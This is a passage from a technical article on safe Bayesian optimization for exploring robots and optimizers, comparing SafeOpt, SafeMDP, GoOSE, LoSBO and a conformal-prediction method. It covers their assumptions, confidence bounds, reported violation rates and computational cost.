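The certificate applies to each plan separately. Lefringhausen and colleagues note that an operator who wants a guarantee for a whole run has to divide the permitted risk among the plans, so five plans with a total risk of 5% would get 1% each. The method also has no equivalent of SageDynX's way back. A drone can hover while it looks for a better plan, but tomatoes keep growing during the search. When the method failed to certify a new plan during a run, which happened in two of the 155 runs, it used the least risky candidate it had found.

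## When do the safety guarantees hold in practice?

The vertical-farm simulation drew its tomatoes from the same prior that the planner assumed. Nothing ensures that a real crop, or a real safety function q, will match the model so well. SafeOpt, SafeMDP and GoOSE prove their safety from roughly the same five assumptions, and measurements can test some of these better than others:

| Assumption | Can safe measurements refute it? | Can they confirm it? |
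|---|---|---|
| The kernel and its length scale suit q | sometimes | no |
| The norm of q is at most B | yes | no |
| q changes by at most L per unit of distance | yes | no |
| The noise is bounded or rarely large | yes | only roughly |
| The seed is safe | yes | yes, apart from noise |

Suppose two noise-free readings in the corridor, half a metre apart, are +1 and −1. With a length scale of one metre, no function of norm below 4.13 fits both, so a user who assumed a norm bound of B = 3 was wrong. But no set of readings can show that B = 5 is right, because q may vary more sharply where nobody has measured. The same two readings rule out any slope bound L below 4 per metre, but they don't bound the slope elsewhere, which is where the agent needs the certificate.

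The proofs assume that q itself belongs to the kernel's class of functions, and a wrong length scale can exclude it. Functions built from a squared-exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but the proofs require more than a close approximation of q.

### The width of the bounds in theory and in the experiments

SafeMDP's theorem multiplies the standard deviation by √β, which grows with the data. Its experiments fixed β at 2, so the bounds extended only 1.41 standard deviations from the mean. GoOSE's experiments fixed β at 3, but GoOSE uses β rather than √β as the multiplier, so its bounds extended 3 standard deviations, more than twice as far.

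Consider a state on the very edge of the certified set, where the lower bound is exactly h. If the model is calibrated, so that q really is normally distributed around the predicted mean, the chance that the state is unsafe is the area of one tail. The table also shows the chance that at least one of 100 such states is unsafe:

| Multiplier | One boundary state | 100 states, independent errors | 100 states, identical errors |
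|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 (SafeMDP) | 7.9% | 99.97% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 90% | 2.3% |
| 3 (GoOSE) | 0.13% | 13% | 0.13% |

Real errors are correlated, because a reading that is too high raises the predictions for all the states around it. The true figure therefore lies between those in the last two columns, and the sum for independent states is only an illustration. Most of the states a rover crosses are also well inside the certified set.

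These algorithms keep the highest lower bound seen so far, so when the confidence intervals are narrow, one reading that is too high by chance can make them treat an unsafe state as safe for the rest of the run.

### Safe at each step, or safe for the whole run?

Two guarantees can use the same δ and mean very different things:

- per step: for each step t, Pr(step t is safe) ≥ 1 − δ;
- whole run: Pr(all steps are safe) ≥ 1 − δ.

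With δ = 5% and 100 steps, the whole-run guarantee means the chance of no violation is at least 95%. Under the per-step guarantee, that chance could be as low as 0.6% if failures are independent, and lower still if they are not. Dividing the permitted risk among the steps, as with the vertical farm's plans, would allow each step a 0.05% risk.

SafeOpt, SafeMDP and GoOSE prove that an entire run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Their theorems require the confidence bounds to hold for every input and every round at once. A multiplier of about 2 on the posterior standard deviation covers only one input at one time, so using it gives up this guarantee. Even a valid δ applies to only one run. If an agency sends out 20 rovers with independent errors and δ = 5% for each, the chance of losing at least one can be as high as 64%.

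A violation-free run counts as only one test of the guarantee, because all its steps share one model and one q. Under the formula used to certify the vertical farm's plans, one clean run gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 95% on the failure probability. Three independent clean runs lower the bound to 63%, and twenty lower it to 14%. Showing that at most 5% of runs fail would take 59 clean runs, far more than most robot experiments include.

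### How often does SafeOpt fail with the wrong settings?

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, put numbers on the gap between theory and practice. They found three problems with SafeOpt and its descendants:

- As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the theorem's β with a guess, such as 3 in GoSafe and 4 in GoSafeOpt.
- The valid formulas need B, which nobody knows how to derive from realistic knowledge of a system.
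- The algorithms need a grid of inputs, which becomes unmanageable with more than a few settings.

The first experiment tested the bounds alone, on 100 random functions of norm 10 with 10,000 data sets for each. With β = 2, the function left the bounds somewhere for 27% of data sets on average. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, which suggests that some functions nearly always left the bounds and others hardly ever did, and a user with a single unknown function can't tell which kind it is.

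They then ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions of one variable, with 10,000 runs per method on each function and 20 queries per run. The final score is the margin by which the recommended input's value exceeds the threshold, divided by the largest possible margin.

| Method | Never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
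| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

Fiedler and colleagues emphasise the 28.6% figure, which comes from the worst of the 100 functions. The average is about 4%, but the worst case is the right test because the theorem guarantees safety for every function that meets its assumptions. With B = 2.5, the average of 0.86% looks acceptable because it is below the permitted risk of 1%, but one function had more than 13 times the permitted risk.

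The table also shows why a user can't just choose a huge B. Nearly a third of the runs never got started with the correct value, and more than two thirds never got started when it was doubled.

A wrong length scale also caused safety violations. When the model's length scale was four times too long, the preprint reports unsafe runs in 12.57% of all cases but in only 943 out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function can't have a lower rate of unsafe runs than the average. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length scale made little visible difference to performance.

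All these tests were stateless. A moving agent crosses many states between measurements, so a false certificate has more chances to do harm.

### Valid bounds, or different assumptions

The first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, is ordinary SafeOpt with a valid multiplier that a computer can easily evaluate. For λ of at most 1, it is

β = B + (ρ/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where K is the table of kernel values between the past queries and ρ limits the noise, as before. This formula uses the information in the queries actually made, whereas the one from Chowdhury and Gopalan uses the most that any queries could have provided.

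In the corridor, with B = 2, ρ = 0.5, λ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, β is 5.1 after ten readings at the door and 6.7 after ten readings at uncorrelated spots. Both values are usable, but they are several times SafeMDP's 1.41, and they are valid only if B is valid.

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) drops B from the safety rule. After a reading y at input x, it certifies every input x′ with

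y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. Since q(x) is at least y − E, the rule is sound for the same reason as SafeOpt's. If L and E are correct, safety is certain and not just probable. The Gaussian process only decides which certified input to try next, so a bad kernel or a small β can waste queries but can't make one unsafe.

For the machine with 14 settings, with L = 0.5, h = 0 and E = 0.2, a reading of 1.8 at setting 2 leaves 1.6 after the allowance for noise, enough to certify settings up to three away. A reading of 0.6 at setting 5 leaves 0.4, so setting 6 stays uncertified. SafeOpt could average several readings at setting 5 to reduce the noise, but LoSBO's rule uses each reading separately, so another reading helps only if it is higher.

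LoSBO also has no proof that it explores everything it could. Its results in the table are better than a user should expect in practice, because the experimenters calculated L from the true function and added 10%. A real user would have to get L some other way, and estimating it from queries doesn't solve the problem, since those queries already have to be safe.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that L and E are still better assumptions than B, because an engineer can understand them and judge them case by case. L might come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulator. That seems right, since an engineer can reason about how much a motor's temperature could rise per volt, whereas few could say whether the function's norm is 3 or 30. But LoSBO's safety guarantee still depends on the engineer's bounds being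 correct.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, still use the function's norm but estimate it from data, with statistical guarantees. They report better performance and safety than earlier methods on physics simulators and a real inverted pendulum. Such an estimate still requires some assumption about the function at points where nobody has measured it.

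SafeMDP's movement tests require only a list of certified states, which LoSBO's rule could in principle supply. The safety argument would still hold, but the proof of complete exploration would not, because it relies on repeated readings narrowing the confidence interval.

### Capping the share of unsafe trials

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about q, but in exchange allows a limited number of violations. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, sets β using online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's intervals according to how often they have recently been wrong.

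The user chooses the number of trials T and the permitted share of unsafe ones, α. After each trial the algorithm updates a running score Δ:

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η(eₜ − α′)

Here eₜ is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size, and α′ is a target slightly below α. The next multiplier is β = Φ⁻¹((1 + Δ)/2) when Δ is strictly between 0 and 1. If Δ is zero or less, β is zero. If Δ is 1 or more, β is infinite and only the safe seed remains available.

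For T = 50, α = 0.3, η = 2 and a starting score of 0, α′ is 0.276. An unsafe first trial followed by three safe ones has this effect:

| Moment | Score Δ | Multiplier β |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After the unsafe trial | 1.45 | infinite |
| After one safe trial | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| After two safe trials | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| After three safe trials | −0.20 | 0 |

The cap holds because a violation can happen only while Δ is below 1, and each violation adds 1.45 to Δ. Δ therefore can't go above 2.45, which limits the run to 15 violations in 50 trials. This limit doesn't depend on the kernel, B or L. But when β is zero, the algorithm accepts any input with a predicted mean of at least h, and such an input could have a 50% chance of being unsafe even if the model is right.

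Zhang and colleagues tested this on a function of one variable with noise-free safety readings, using a model whose length scale was three times too long. With α = 0.3, SAFE-BOCP kept its share of unsafe trials below the cap throughout and reached 97.5% of the best value by trial 20. SafeOpt reached 94.5% by trial 25, and its share of unsafe trials was above 30% for much of the run.

When the kernel and the norm bound were both correct, SafeOpt reached about 83% in 20 trials with no violations. SAFE-BOCP, the conformal method, did only slightly better, reaching 84.5% with α = 0.1, but with up to two violations.

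If the safety readings are noisy, the algorithm can't be sure which trials were unsafe, so it counts a trial as unsafe unless the reading clears the threshold by some margin. The cap on unsafe trials then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For 25 trials, δ = 0.1 and normally distributed noise, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. A user who doesn't know the noise distribution can estimate its tail from samples, but with the inequality that Zhang and colleagues use, this example would need about 85,000 noise samples for 95% confidence.

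### Does a cap help if one violation ends the run?

The safety guarantees are usually inadequate when a violation can destroy the equipment. For example, a 30% cap on violations would permit the loss of 15 rovers in 50 trials. The algorithm also becomes more conservative only after a violation, which is too late if that violation destroyed the only rover.

Setting α below 1/T, so that the cap permits no violations, doesn't work either. Without assumptions about q, an algorithm can be certain of avoiding a violation only if it stays in the seed. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every α above zero, but the proof holds only if α′ is non-negative. With η = 2 and a starting score of 0, the cap must therefore be at least 1.5 violations per run.

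When β becomes infinite, the algorithm withdraws every certificate outside the seed. In the stateless setting, the next query returns to the seed. But a rover several squares away would have to drive back through states no longer certified as safe. SafeMDP avoids this problem because its certified set never shrinks.

A cap makes more sense when violations are undesirable but tolerable. Zhang and colleagues also test on film recommendations, counting one as "unsafe" if the user gives the film fewer than four stars out of five. A cap might also suit a robot that can fall over without damage.

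### The cost of checking every state

Even when all the assumptions are right, the algorithms have to be fast enough to run. SafeOpt needs a grid to handle continuous domains, a difficulty that motivated *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* and several other works. To find expanders, SafeOpt may have to compare every certified input with every uncertified one. If half the inputs are certified, a grid of 10,000 inputs has 25 million such pairs, and adding a third setting with 100 values increases that to 250 billion. Fiedler and colleagues consider such methods impractical for more than about three dimensions.

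LoS-GP-UCB applies LoSBO's safety rule without a grid. After a reading y, every point within a distance (y − E − h)/L of the measured point counts as safe, so the safe set is a union of balls. The algorithm searches each ball for the highest upper confidence bound with an ordinary local optimiser, and does not use expanders.

In one dimension, the method did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also tested it on functions of two, six and ten variables, but only against random search. These tests show that the method can run in ten dimensions, but they are weaker evidence of how well it explores them.

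An agent that moves also has to check its return paths. SafeMDP recomputes these paths, the certified set and a route to the next target after each measurement. On the Mars map, with a separate state for each move, the graph has about 42,000 states and 66,000 links, which a modern computer can handle easily. A grid over six state variables, the kind GoSafeOpt was designed to avoid, would be far larger.

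The implementation of the return test also affects how much computation it takes. A program that rechecks the whole map each time it extends the returnable set by one move needs 1,000 passes over the map for a return path of 1,000 moves, while a single backward search follows each link at most once.

Programs can also reuse earlier work. In the GoOSE experiments, Turchetta and colleagues started each round of policy iteration, a standard planning method, from the previous round's policy. SafeMDP could similarly keep its old return paths and search only from newly certified states, because it never withdraws a certificate. If the operator corrects the length scale during a run, the program can no longer rely on those paths and has to recheck the whole map. The recheck may show that the rover is somewhere with no certified return path.
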